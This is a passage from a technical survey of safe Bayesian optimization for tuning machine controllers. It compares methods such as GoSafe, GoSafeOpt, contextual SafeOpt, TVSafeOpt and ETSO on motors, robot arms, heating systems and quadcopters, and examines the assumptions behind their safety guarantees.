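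They then tuned the six gains of a real motor, with five runs of 100 trials for each method. The score rewards fast settling and penalizes overshoot and steady-state error.

| Method | Best score | Threshold violations in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting gains | 11.7 | – |
| LineBO, coordinate directions | 13.3 | 1 |
| LineBO, descent directions | 14.7 | 4 |
| LineBO, random directions | 12.2 | 5 |
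| Swarm SafeOpt | 21.4 | 39 |
| Swarm StageOpt | 23.7 | 61 |
| SafeCtrlBO | 28.8 | 39 |

SafeCtrlBO found the best gains, but 39 violations in 500 trials is far from whole-run safety. According to Wang and colleagues, most violations broke the minimum score, fewer broke the limit on steady-state error, and neither kind meant that the motor was unsafe. Yet they introduce the steady-state limit as a safety constraint that keeps the motor stable. If a threshold only guides the search, it shouldn't count as a safety threshold, and violations of the actual safety threshold should be reported separately.

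The LineBO counts cover only the minimum score because, according to Wang and colleagues, LineBO can't handle separate safety functions. That may be true of the code they used, but the method allows several constraints, as in the accelerator study, which had 224.

### Larger problems with weaker safety

Work on problems with even more parameters has tended to relax the safety requirement. In *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Jing, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested their method on problems with up to 100 parameters. The method runs trials around the current setting to estimate the gradients of the objective and the constraints, then takes one step to improve the objective, with a penalty that moves the setting back towards the feasible region. They prove that the error grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, but the guarantee is for a point that satisfies the local conditions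 for an optimum, which may not be the best setting overall.

The method learns from infeasible trials, and Jing and colleagues point out that this separates it from safe Bayesian optimization. It suits a simulator or a design calculation with 100 parameters. On HIPA, an infeasible trial could shut down the beam, so the line methods, which take smaller, certified steps, are still the better choice.

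## GoSafe and safe regions cut off from the starting point

SafeOpt, StageOpt, GoOSE and LineBO can all fail to reach a good, safe setting. This can happen because the safe settings form separate regions, or because the certificate is too conservative to cover the safe settings in between.

*BOATS* (2024), on the active control of thermoacoustic systems, where heat and sound drive each other, gives an example with two separate safe regions. Its one parameter is safe from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, and the best setting is 14. From a seed in the lower region, SafeOpt finds the best setting in that region but never reaches 14.

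Setting 5 in the six-setting example is a case of excessive caution, since a finer grid was enough to reach it. A narrower band, a smaller L that is still correct, or more trials can also help in such cases. None of these can extend a Lipschitz certificate across a stretch of unsafe settings. The certificate covers every setting within some radius, so reaching the far side would mean certifying part of the unsafe stretch as safe, which a correct L and a valid band rule out.

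The two cases look alike during a run because the safe set stops growing in both, but the values at its edge can help tell them apart. Once SafeOpt has stopped, a certified setting with an uncertified neighbour one grid step away must have a value below h + L·step + ε, which is 1.25 in the example. Setting 4 has a value of 0.95, and the search cannot expand past it because the grid step is long. On a fine grid with a tight L, the search stops at values close to the threshold, and beyond them is either an unsafe stretch or a passage whose values are too low to certify.

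### Why trial outcomes alone can't bridge a gap

Suppose a safety function with threshold 0 has the same two safe regions as the thermoacoustic example and falls to its lowest value, −1, at 11. A second function is identical up to 11 and stays at −1 from there on, so everything beyond 9 is unsafe. The second function never changes faster than the first, so any Lipschitz constant that is correct for the first is also correct for the second.

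Trials below 9 produce the same readings under both functions. Any algorithm, however it selects its trials, therefore has the same probability of ever running a trial beyond 9 whichever function is the true one. To be safe for the whole run under the second function, it must keep this probability at or below δ, so it has at most a probability of δ of finding the safe region on the right when that region exists.

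The argument holds only if the user's assumptions allow both functions. A kernel can exclude the second one, for example a periodic or linear kernel when the engineer knows that the function has that form. The common bell-shaped kernel helps little, since its predictions return to the prior within about three length-scales. A seed in each region also solves the problem, and data from another task can too.

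*Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (2022) tested several algorithms on functions with several safe regions. On one function, with seeds placed around a single local optimum, no algorithm left that optimum's region at any safety threshold. A modified version of SAFE-UCB found better optima elsewhere, but with many unsafe trials. In another test, one method found the global optimum from seeds at two other local optima, even though the threshold put the three optima in separate safe regions. The paper concludes that varied information about the safe regions near the optimum is likely to help.

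Another option is to take more risk. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) treats a setting as safe if μ(x) + βσ(x) clears the threshold, which lets the search jump between regions. To make each trial safe with probability at least α, the paper requires

Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A positive β, the optimistic case, therefore promises less than an even chance. At β = 0.5 the promise is 31% per trial, and a promise of 90% needs a β of −1.28 or lower, which turns the "upper" bound into a lower one. The paper argues that in many applications a fair share of settings is safe even under random search. That may be reasonable where failures are cheap, but it is far from whole-run safety.

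### GoSafe watches the trial while it runs

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco et al., 2021) reaches safe regions cut off from the starting point by using more information from each trial. Sensors measure the robot's state throughout the trial. For a pendulum, the state is its angles and angular speeds. If the state drifts towards danger, the program can interrupt the trial and switch to a backup policy, a controller known to keep the robot safe from its current state.

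To find backup policies, GoSafe makes safety depend on the starting state s as well as on the setting x:

g(x, s) = the lowest value of ḡ along the path that starts at s under setting x

ḡ measures the safety of a single state, for example by its distance from a wall. An ordinary trial starts from a fixed state s₀ and is safe if g(x, s₀) ≥ 0.

The safe set now contains pairs of a setting and a state. A new pair (x′, s′) joins it if, for every constraint, some certified pair (x, s) has

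ℓ(x, s) − L·d(x, x′) − Lₛ·(d(s, s′) + r) ≥ 0

Lₛ limits how fast g changes with the starting state. A grid covers the states, and r is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. At s₀, this joint safe set contains the settings that SafeOpt would certify, and at any other state it contains those that can serve as backup policies there.

In each round, GoSafe runs the first of these stages that still has something to learn:

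1. SafeOpt searches over the settings, with every trial starting from s₀.
2. GoSafe explores certified pairs, so trials also start from other states. It tries the expander with the widest interval on any safety function, in order to find backups for more states.
3. GoSafe searches globally. It tries the most uncertain setting outside the safe set, from a starting state that has a backup, and switches to the backup if the state reaches the border of the safe set.

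The border consists of the grid states that have a certified setting but lie next to a state that has none. If a global trial ends without reaching the border, its pair joins the safe set and the first two stages explore around it. If GoSafe interrupts the trial, it records the pair and retries it only after the safe set has grown enough for the trial to get past the point where it stopped. An interruption doesn't show that the setting is unsafe. The global search comes last because, with few backups, GoSafe would have to interrupt almost every trial.

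### What GoSafe's theorems promise

The safety proof relies on two facts. The state's path is continuous, so it must pass through the border before reaching a state without a backup. The system also has the Markov property, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state and the controller, so a backup certified from a state works however the robot got there.

With probability at least 1 − δ, ḡ stays at or above zero at every moment of every trial. The theorem assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm, the band multiplier from SafeOpt-MC, known Lipschitz constants, a seed whose constraint value exceeds the threshold by more than Lₛ·r, and continuous monitoring of the state.

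The optimality theorem guarantees a setting within ε of the best one in an enlarged reachable set. This set contains what SafeOpt-style steps can certify, plus any setting whose path, from a starting state with a backup, never touches the border. The result is the global optimum only if the best setting's path from s₀ meets this condition, which nobody can check before the run. A controller that performs best by swinging through states for which GoSafe has found no backup would fail the condition, and GoSafe would interrupt it every time.

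Under the proof, GoSafe may also run a global trial for every uncertified pair of setting and state before the safe set has to grow. With 2,500 settings and 20 values for each of a pendulum's four state variables, there are 400 million pairs.

### The pendulum experiment

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum. They tuned two gains between 0 and 1, and the angles of the pole and the rotating arm had to stay within 90 degrees. They ran 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt, 100 of the second stage and then the global search. GoSafe interrupted most of the global trials, but it eventually found a second safe region, whose best controller scored slightly higher than the first region's best. The pole never dropped in two independent runs.

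EIC, a standard constrained method that discourages failures without forbidding them, found similar controllers in 28 and 18 trials and dropped the pole 10 and 7 times. GoSafe used at least 120 trials before its global search began. A hundred extra safe trials are worth running on a robot that breaks when it falls, though many people would choose EIC for a sturdy laboratory pendulum.

EIC's failures show that unsafe gains exist, but the paper doesn't report whether GoSafe had to jump over any to get from one safe area to the other. The gains between the two areas may have been safe but uncertified. Baumann and colleagues set the kernel's length-scale to 0.01, so two gains only 0.03 apart have a correlation of 0.03, and each of the 20 SafeOpt trials could therefore extend the certified area only slightly.

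The implementation also departs from the theory by taking measurements 50 times per second instead of continuously. To compensate, the program switched to the backup whenever the lower bound on the remaining margin fell below 1 radian, a large reserve given that the margin is at most about 1.57 radians. After an interruption, the program also gave the GP a constraint value of zero as if it had measured that value. The setting's true value is unknown in such cases, so the theorem doesn't cover the resulting confidence band.

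### GoSafeOpt learns backups from states already visited

GoSafe's deliberate exploration of the state space becomes infeasible for machines with many state variables. With 20 values for each of six variables, the grid has 64 million states, and GoSafe would have to pair each one with every setting. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) removes this exploration stage.

GoSafeOpt uses the Markov property to collect backups without extra trials. If setting x completes a safe trial from s₀, x is also safe when started from any state along that path. GoSafeOpt therefore stores each measured state of a safe trial together with its setting. One trial can supply dozens of backup states, and the work of collecting them hardly depends on the number of state variables.

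The algorithm alternates between SafeOpt from s₀ and global trials, also from s₀. During a global trial, it lets the machine continue from state s only if some stored pair (x_b, s_b) satisfies, for every constraint,

ℓ(x_b) ≥ Lₛ·(d(s, s_b) + Ξ)

where Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements under any action. If no pair passes, the program switches to the backup with the largest remaining margin.

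Suppose the constraint is clearance from a wall, a stored setting has a lower bound of 6 cm, Lₛ is 2 and Ξ is 1 cm. The trial may continue while the state is within 2 cm of the stored one. By the next measurement it can be at most 3 cm away, where the backup is still guaranteed a clearance of at least 6 − 2·3 = 0 cm. Because the check allows for this movement, the proof works with measurements at intervals. If Ξ were 3 cm, the state would have to match the stored one exactly, and if Ξ were larger, the program would interrupt every trial at the start.

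If a global trial finishes uninterrupted, its setting joins the safe set and SafeOpt explores around it. If GoSafeOpt interrupts the trial, it stores the setting and the state where the trial stopped, and checks the setting again once it has new backups. Between two expansions it tries each uncertified setting at most once, so 2,500 settings mean at most 2,500 global trials, which is still a lot but far fewer than GoSafe's impractical 400 million.

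Under its assumptions, GoSafeOpt keeps every trial safe with probability at least 1 − δ and finds a setting within ε of the global optimum, provided that the optimum is "discoverable". A sufficient condition is that some setting in the optimum's region produces a trajectory that stays close enough to the stored states, and that SafeOpt's steps lead from that setting to the optimum. The optimum's own trajectory need not stay that close. Sukhija and colleagues write that many practical problems meet the condition, since good controllers tend to visit similar states. This seems plausible for a robot following a fixed path, but it is an empirical claim, and a much more aggressive controller may reach speeds not seen in any safe trial.

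### GoSafeOpt on a robot arm

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a seven-joint robot arm, the Franka Emika Panda, in simulation and on hardware. They compared it with SafeOpt, or with SafeOpt's swarm version when there were more than two parameters.

| Task | State variables | Parameters | Runs × trials | Share of unsafe trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position (simulated) | 6 | 2 | 20 × 200 | about 0.1% |
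| Follow a path (simulated) | 7 | 4 | 20 × 200 | 0 |
| Follow a path beside a wall (real arm) | 6 | 3 | 3 × 50 | 0 |

The first task is the clearest test of separate regions, because a grid search in the simulator showed that a separate safe region exists. GoSafeOpt reached it and came within 0.007 of the best value on the grid. SafeOpt hardly improved on its seed, because the seed already contained a near-optimal setting for its own region.

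About four of the 4,000 trials in that task were unsafe, and if they fell in different runs, four of the 20 runs broke whole-run safety. Sukhija and colleagues report that these trials happened in the SafeOpt stage and expect that SafeOpt would also have had unsafe trials if it had started in that region. This points to a gap in the design, because the program monitors only global trials. Certified settings run to the end without a backup, so a wrong certificate has the same consequences as in SafeOpt.

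In the simulated path task, GoSafeOpt clearly beat the swarm version. EIC performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run.

On the real arm, the parameters scaled the manufacturer's stiffness gains between 0 and 1.2, and every run started at 0.6. The program checked the state 100 times per second and, in at least one global trial, steered the arm away from the wall after it came too close. GoSafeOpt found a better controller than the swarm search, and neither made an unsafe trial. GoSafeOpt chose 1.2, the top of the allowed range, for two of the three gains, so a wider range might have included a better controller. Sukhija and colleagues say they can't prove that this task has separate safe regions. The global trials may instead have helped by avoiding slow expansion within a connected safe region.

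The hardware tests replaced the formula above with a simpler check, which lets a trial continue while the state stays within a set distance of stored states. Sukhija and colleagues set this distance by a kernel correlation of 0.9, or about 0.46 length-scales for the kernel on the real arm. They say that suitable distances would preserve the safety guarantee, but they used a simulator to find ranges for their distance, β and the kernel, then adjusted the remaining parameters in controlled tests on the arm. They also limited each stage to a fixed number of trials.

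A toy problem in the paper's appendix shows the effect of such limits. The algorithm found the better region sooner with five local trials before each global search than with ten. With only one local trial, it had too few backups and stayed at a poor setting. All runs were safe, even though the simulated system's motion was slightly noisy.

### When an interruption keeps the machine safe

GoSafe's guarantee requires that the measured state determine everything that happens next. Stenger and colleagues point out that ordinary Bayesian optimization doesn't need this condition, so it works with proprietary controllers, with controllers that have internal memory, and without any record of the state. The integral part of a common industrial controller, for example, adds up past errors. Two trials can pass through the same position and speed with different accumulated errors and then continue differently,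 so a backup that worked in one may fail in the other. Adding the accumulated error to the state solves this if the engineer can read it. The quadrotor's on-board controller was proprietary, so nobody could be sure that the state was complete.

Sensor noise is easier to handle. Sukhija and colleagues add a margin to Ξ that covers the likely measurement error and accept an extra failure probability. Their lemma applies to a single check, but a ten-second trial with 100 checks per second has 1,000. Keeping the extra risk for that trial below 5% means allowing each check only 0.005%, and the limit per check must be even lower for a whole run.

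The program must also be able to react faster than danger develops. Ξ has to hold for any action, including those of an untested controller. Sukhija and colleagues admit that estimating it can be hard, and suggest experiments with the initial safe controller or a simulator. The initial controller is usually slow, so experiments with it will underestimate Ξ. The motors' maximum force gives a sounder limit. The limit must also allow for movement while the program switches controllers. An arm moving at one metre per second travels a centimetre between checks made 100 times a second, and another centimetre if the switch takes ten milliseconds.

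Some harms happen before any program can react. A painful pulse from a spinal electrode can't be undone, and on HIPA the first excessive loss reading already stops the beam. For such systems, a trial is a single outcome, so the argument about the two functions applies in full.

The two algorithms also don't cover harm that accumulates during a trial. Both define safety as the lowest value along the path, so a safe first part followed by a safe second part is safe overall. Suppose a motor can tolerate 10 units of heating per trial. A global trial that uses 6 units before the switch and a backup that uses 5 are each within the limit, but together they exceed it. Including the motor's temperature in the state would turn this into a limit on a single state, which the algorithms can handle, but each added state variable makes it less likely that stored states lie close to new ones.

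Even with a suitable machine, the backups are only as trustworthy as the lower bound ℓ, which in both algorithms depends on the norm bound B. But the interruption argument doesn't need a GP. If the noise had a known limit E, the lowest reading on a completed trial minus E would also be a valid lower bound, as in the LoSBO algorithm of Fiedler and colleagues. The argument would still need Lₛ and Ξ, but unlike B, both describe the machine's physical behaviour.

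Reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a policy from many interactions, uses backups in a similar way. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes its own algorithm, SOOPER, and the earlier SAILR, which both treat an episode as ended whenever the backup policy has to step in. The paper criticizes safe Bayesian optimization for typically ignoring the Markov structure of such problems and for handling only a few parameters. GoSafe and GoSafeOpt do use this structure, but the criticism about parameters still applies to them, since none of their experiments tuned more than four.

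## Changing contexts and drifting objectives

The algorithms so far assume that a setting's value never changes, so a setting that was safe in the first trial is still safe in the hundredth. But conditions that the engineer can measure, such as speed, load or outdoor temperature, may change between trials. The model can take such a condition, called a context, as an extra input. The machine may also drift over time, for example as a motor wears, and sensors may not show it. Under drift, safety certificates have to expire, because a setting that was safe earlier may no longer be.

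### One model for all contexts

In the contextual version of SafeOpt-MC by Berkenkamp and colleagues, the program reads the context z before each trial and then chooses a setting x for it. One GP covers both through a product of two kernels:

k((x, z), (x′, z′)) = k_x(x, x′) · k_z(z, z′)

One trial is very informative about another only if both their settings and their contexts are similar. The algorithm computes the safe set, expanders and maximizers only for the current context, but it uses data from all contexts.

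The earlier one-trial example, with its reading of 1.5 at x = 0, shows how far a safety certificate extends to other contexts. If the trial took place in context z = 0 and k_z has the same bell shape as k_x, the lower bound at x = 0 stays above the threshold in any context up to 0.56 length-scales away. At the untested setting x = 0.5, the bound stays above the threshold only up to 0.26 length-scales away.

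More trials in the old context barely help. Even with exact values of f at every setting in context 0, and f = 1.5 at x = 0, the program could certify x = 0 as safe only up to 0.67 length-scales away. Beyond that distance, the model's uncertainty about the new context is too large for the margin.

A new context can therefore have no certified setting. The theorem by Berkenkamp and colleagues assumes that every context that occurs has at least one. They suggest that the user either supply a safe seed for each context or let the program stop and ask an expert.

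Under this assumption, whole-run safety holds for all contexts together with probability at least 1 − δ. The information gain γ now covers settings and contexts jointly, which widens the band. The guarantee of a near-optimal setting is weaker, because it applies to a context only after enough trials in that context, and the environment determines when that context recurs. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) argues that expecting each context value to appear frequently is impractical when conditions keep changing. The bound also doesn't account for what the program learns from neighbouring contexts, which in practice can avoid many trials.

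### Flying faster in small steps

Berkenkamp and colleagues used flying speed as the context in their quadrotor experiments. They had already tuned the controller to fly a circle at one metre per second. For each further trial, they set the speed to the highest value at which at least one controller setting was certified safe under the model, so the safe set was never empty.

The experiments used a Matérn kernel with a length-scale of 0.25 metres per second over speeds, so the correlation between speeds of 1 and 1.1 metres per second was 0.85, but between 1 and 1.8 it was only 0.03. Data from the slow circle could be used to certify almost nothing as safe at 1.8, so the search had to go through the speeds in between.

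The vehicle reached 1.8 metres per second. The best controller at that speed was gentler than the one for the slow circle, because the vehicle lagged further behind its target and aggressive gains became unsafe. Any higher speed would have broken the limit on tracking error. The method worked well here partly because the researchers could choose the speed, unlike a context such as the weather.

### Heating a room in changing weather

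In *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning*, Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues (2019) tuned the two gains of a controller that regulates the hot water flowing through a radiator. The context was the outdoor temperature at the start of each day, which they could not choose. They used a room simulation supplied by Siemens, driven by weather measurements from the Swiss town of Zug between October 2016 and March 2017. Each trial lasted a day, so the period gives about 145 trials.

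The objective was a cost with four equally weighted parts: the time to warm the room, the overshoot, the movement of the valve and the size of the control signal, a proxy for energy use. The first three also had safety limits, set so that 97.5% of past values counted as safe. In each trial, the program chose the certified gains with the lowest plausible cost, which is the greedy SAFE-UCB rule applied to a cost. Fiducioso and colleagues rejected SafeOpt's rule because it explored for so long that results were still poor after a whole heating season.

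They compared the average cost over the season with that of the fixed gains Siemens uses. Each figure is the median of five runs.

| Method | Cost reduction |
|---|---|
| Adaptive tuning with a simple room model | 13% |
| Bayesian optimization | 24% |
| Bayesian optimization with context | 28% |
| Safe Bayesian optimization with context | 32% |

Safety also made the search more efficient. The unrestricted contextual method eventually found the same gains, but only after trying many bad ones across the whole range. The safe method started near the fixed gains and beat every alternative after ten days.

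The 32% saving is in the combined cost, not in energy or money. The paper also doesn't count the days on which a constraint failed. It gives much stronger evidence for the method's efficiency in a realistic simulation than for its safety.

The final safe sets at −5 °C and +5 °C were different. Without context, a program that had learned only on mild days would still apply its old safety certificates on the first cold day, without increasing its uncertainty. The best gains also rose sharply at about −3 °C, which Fiducioso and colleagues attribute to an automatic system that changes the water temperature. Their kernel assumes that costs vary very smoothly with outdoor temperature. The best gains can jump even when costs vary smoothly, but if the costs jumped too, a certificate from −2 °C could be wrong at −4 °C.

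The outdoor temperature also changes during the day, but the model uses one value per trial. Stenger and colleagues describe a context as a disturbance that can be approximated as constant during a trial. When this approximation is poor, the variation within a trial becomes part of the noise.

### Time as a context that never returns

Stenger and colleagues note that time can also serve as a context, although it always increases, so each value occurs only once. A space-time kernel multiplies the kernel over settings by one over time, k_x(x, x′) · k_t(t, t′), so a measurement has less influence as it ages.

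If k_t has a length-scale of 10 steps in the one-trial example, the lower bound at x = 0 stays above the threshold for five steps after the reading, and the lower bound at x = 0.5 does so for two. Without new trials, the whole certified set then disappears. This is sensible, because an old reading is weak evidence about a machine that has kept changing.

*An optimization method to compensate accelerator performance drifts* (2022) applies this approach to particle accelerators. The program uses observations, whose influence depends on when they were made, to calculate the probability that each candidate is safe. In a test on a drifting function of one parameter, each trial had to have a safety probability of at least 0.9.

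Original SafeOpt can't forget in this way, because its lower bounds never fall.

### TVSafeOpt

TVSafeOpt, the algorithm in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, keeps SafeOpt's structure but lets certificates expire. Besides the space-time kernel, it uses a known limit Δ on how much any value can change in one time step. Before intersecting the old interval with the GP's current one, it widens the old interval by Δ on both sides:

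Cₜ(x) = [ℓₜ₋₁(x) − Δ, uₜ₋₁(x) + Δ] ∩ Qₜ(x)

The lower bound can now fall, but by no more than Δ per step. The safe set, with thresholds shifted to zero, is

Sₜ = all x′ in D such that, for every constraint i, some x in Sₜ₋₁ has ℓᵢ(x) − L·d(x, x′) − Δ ≥ 0

The extra Δ is a margin for one more step of drift. A setting that no longer passes leaves the set, so the set can shrink or become empty. Under this rule, a setting can be certified only from one that was certified a step earlier, so an empty set stays empty until someone supplies a new seed.

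Suppose a setting's lower bound is 0.3 above the threshold h, Δ is 0.1, and neither new trials nor neighbouring settings add evidence. The table shows the remaining margin above h at each step. The last two columns assume that the true value started exactly at the lower bound and fell faster than Δ allows.

| Steps since the last trial | Margin at 0.1 per step | Margin after TVSafeOpt's reserve | True margin at 0.15 per step | True margin at 0.2 per step |
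|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Based on the drift limit alone, the setting stays certified as safe for three steps. With the reserve, TVSafeOpt drops it after two. Testing the setting again renews the certification if the readings are good enough, so the search has to keep returning to settings it already knows.

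The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial satisfies the constraints at the time it runs. It requires a correct Δ and the usual assumptions, applied to functions of both settings and time.

### Why optimality has to wait

The second theorem guarantees that TVSafeOpt eventually finds a near-optimal setting among those it can reach, but only in periods when the problem has stopped changing. While the function is changing, there is a limit to how accurately any algorithm can know it. If readings have a noise standard deviation of 0.3 and the value may change by 0.1 per step, averaging the last two readings leaves a noise of 0.21 and a possible drift error of 0.05, which add up to 0.26. With three readings the sum is 0.27, and it keeps growing as more are added. Plain averaging therefore never gets the error down to 0.1, which would take nine readings if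 the function were fixed.

For a machine that wears continuously, the theorem thus guarantees safety but not how close the settings come to the moving optimum. This gap matters because continuous wear is the usual reason for choosing such an algorithm.

TVSafeOpt was safer and performed better than SafeOpt on synthetic functions that changed with time. A case study with gas compressors also supported its safety. Because SafeOpt assumes no drift, these comparisons mainly show the harm of ignoring it.

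### When drift is faster than assumed

If the true drift exceeds Δ, the safety theorem no longer applies. In the table, a drift of 0.15 per step makes the setting unsafe at the third step. The plain three-step rule would still allow a trial then, but TVSafeOpt has already dropped the setting. At 0.2 per step, the value is below the threshold after two steps, but TVSafeOpt would still allow the trial.

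The reserve protects less when margins are large, because settings stay certified for longer and small errors in Δ add up. A setting with a margin of 3 would stay certified for 29 steps, and a drift of 0.104 per step, only 4% above the limit, would make it unsafe by then.

A very high Δ is safe but uses many trials to renew certificates. If each certificate lasts ten steps and each trial renews only one setting, the search can keep about ten settings certified, with no trials left for expansion. A practical user would therefore retest important settings well before their certificates expire. The paper also offers a practical version without Lipschitz constants, in which the time kernel alone determines when certificates expire. The kernel's length-scale is easier to set than a bound on the RKHS norm, but an engineer who knows how quickly a part wears can probably justify a value of Δ more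 easily than a length-scale.

### Sudden changes that nobody measures

A drift limit suits gradual wear. If a machine can change abruptly, Δ has to cover the largest jump at every step, and hardly any certificate would survive that. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, instead treat the function as fixed until a reading contradicts the model. Their algorithm, ETSO, runs SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant for a set number of rounds and then keeps the setting with the best predicted value. After every trial it checks whether

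|y − μ(x)| > a·σ(x) + b

where a and b grow slowly with the number of rounds since the last reset. If so, it deletes the old data, switches to a backup controller, sets a new threshold just below the backup's score and starts again.

The check is least sensitive during exploration, when SafeOpt picks the most uncertain settings. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a failure probability of 0.1 and ten rounds since the last reset, the version used in the experiments triggers a reset at a discrepancy of about 0.4 where the model's standard deviation is 0.1, but only at about 1.6 where it is 0.5. A sudden drop of 1 would cause a reset in the first case but not in the second.

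ETSO also can't react to a change until it has run a trial in the changed system. Its safety result therefore assumes that the setting in use when the change happens doesn't cause a failure, that the check detects every relevant change, and that the backup is safe before and after the change. The proof is short because these assumptions remove most of the difficulty.

Holzapfel and colleagues tuned four gains on a small quadcopter that flew a figure of eight. In simulation, they multiplied the gains of its inner attitude controller by 0.65 after 30 of 60 rounds. With unlimited exploration, SafeOpt crashed the quadcopter after the change in all 50 runs. A version that stopped exploring after 15 rounds had no crashes, and neither did ETSO. When only the shape of the path was altered and performance hardly changed, ETSO didn't reset.

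On the real vehicle, with the attitude gains multiplied by 0.4, both versions of SafeOpt crashed in two of ten runs and ETSO never crashed. A difference of two crashes could easily be due to chance, so the simulation is stronger evidence. The simulation also shows that continued exploration with outdated safety certificates caused the danger, since the version that had settled on one controller survived the same change.

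### Choosing between forgetting and resetting

In their 2026 survey, Stenger and colleagues describe the same choice for time-varying optimization in general. Modeling the drift can give better performance if the engineer knows how the system changes. Resetting doesn't require that knowledge, but it depends more on a good model of how the function varies between settings, because the program has to distinguish a real change from a poor prediction.

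The survey gives two examples that combine safety with time-varying controller tuning: the quadcopter study and 2021 work by König and colleagues, who used a space-time model to tune a simulated rotary axis drive whose damping drifted linearly. Holzapfel and colleagues describe this method as a form of GoOSE for adaptive control and group it with the contextual methods.

Forgetting and resetting do not protect a machine if a sudden change makes it dangerous in the middle of a trial. For such systems, Holzapfel and colleagues suggest adding the interruptions used in GoSafe, though a backup controller learned before the change would also have to work after it.

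## Simulators, data from earlier tasks and learned priors

A context lets one model learn from trials under other conditions on the same machine. Evidence can also come from a simulator, a similar machine or earlier searches. A safe search can use this evidence to choose the safe seed, to set the GP's mean and kernel, or as extra data. In each case, a misleading source can make the search unsafe.

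The simplest use of a model is to supply the seed, and Stenger and colleagues note that any kind of model can do this. An engineer can search a simulator freely, crash it as often as necessary, and begin the real search at the best setting found. This saves the trials that a search from cautious gains would need to reach a good region. But every safety proof assumes a safe seed, so an error in the simulator can make the first trial unsafe, and δ doesn't cover that risk. If the engineer can show that the simulator's error never exceeds e, any setting with a simulated value of at least h + e is a valid seed. With e = 1 and h = 0, a simulated value of 1.5 qualifies but 0.8 doesn't.

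A seed can also serve as a fallback. In *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (2024), if the task changes so much that the program can't certify any setting as safe, it returns to the seed. This is safe only if the seed is also safe for the new task.

A simulator can also supply the GP's mean, so that the GP only has to model the difference between machine and simulator. In the earlier one-trial example, the lower bound at x = 3 was −1.98. If the simulator gives 2.5 there and matches the reading at x = 0, the lower bound rises to about 0.5, and the search can certify x = 3 without a trial nearby. B must then bound the norm of the difference, which is small and smooth if the simulator is good. A simulator with a sharp feature that the machine lacks can make the difference rougher than the original function.

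Simulations can also supply the kernel's length-scale. A simulator that leaves out friction or delays may respond too smoothly, which makes the length-scale too long. This error led to unsafe trials in the tests by Fiedler and colleagues.

### How much one task says about another

The remaining option is to put the outside readings into the GP as data, marked as coming from another task. A multi-task GP usually multiplies the kernel over settings by a correlation between tasks:

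k((x, t), (x′, t′)) = ρ·k(x, x′) for different tasks t and t′

The correlation ρ is 1 within a task. A simulator reading is weaker evidence about the machine than a reading from the machine itself, and how much weaker depends on the ρ between the two.

Suppose unlimited simulation has given the simulator's exact value g(x) at every setting, and both functions have prior standard deviation 1. Before any real trial, the prediction for the machine at x has mean ρ·g(x) and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). The table gives the result for a simulated value of 1.5 and a band multiplier of 2.

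| Correlation ρ | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | −0.98 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 1.43 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0, the program certifies the setting as safe without any real trials if it assumes a correlation of 0.8 or more. If it assumes 0.95 when the true correlation is 0.5, it calculates a risk of less than 1 in 100,000, but the real risk is 19%.

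A few trials give only a poor estimate of ρ. *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports a test with a true correlation of 0.8 and 13 readings spread over three tasks. Across 25 repetitions, the fitted correlation often had the wrong sign or hit the limit of its range. The usual large-sample formula for the standard error is (1 − ρ²)/√N, so estimating a correlation of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 56 independent pairs of readings, and neighbouring readings of a smooth function are far from independent. A bad estimate wastes some trials in ordinary optimization, but in a safe search it can also lead the algorithm to certify an unsafe setting.

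### Widening the band for an unknown correlation

Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2023), in *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, therefore treat the correlation as uncertain. The user supplies a prior over possible correlations, and after each trial the program samples from the posterior to find a range that contains the true correlation with probability at least 1 − δ₁. Their theorem replaces the band multiplier β with

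γ·β + 2λ·‖y‖/σₙ

where ‖y‖ is the length of the vector of all readings, simulated ones included, and σₙ is the noise standard deviation. Here γ is not the information gain. Both γ and λ are factors that grow with the range of correlations. The band holds with probability at least (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂), where δ₂ is the failure probability of the ordinary band.

With one simulator and a range of correlations from about 0.5 to 0.9, the theorem allows γ = 1.09 and λ = 2, with the posterior standard deviation computed at a correlation of 0.6. For the setting in the table, the first term is then equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.87, twice the 0.44 for a correlation known to be 0.9. That increase seems reasonable when ρ is unknown. The second term, however, reaches 160 after 10 real trials and 150 simulated ones, with readings of typical size 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, compared with an ordinary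 multiplier of 2. With a band that wide, the algorithm could certify almost nothing as safe, and the term grows with every simulated reading.

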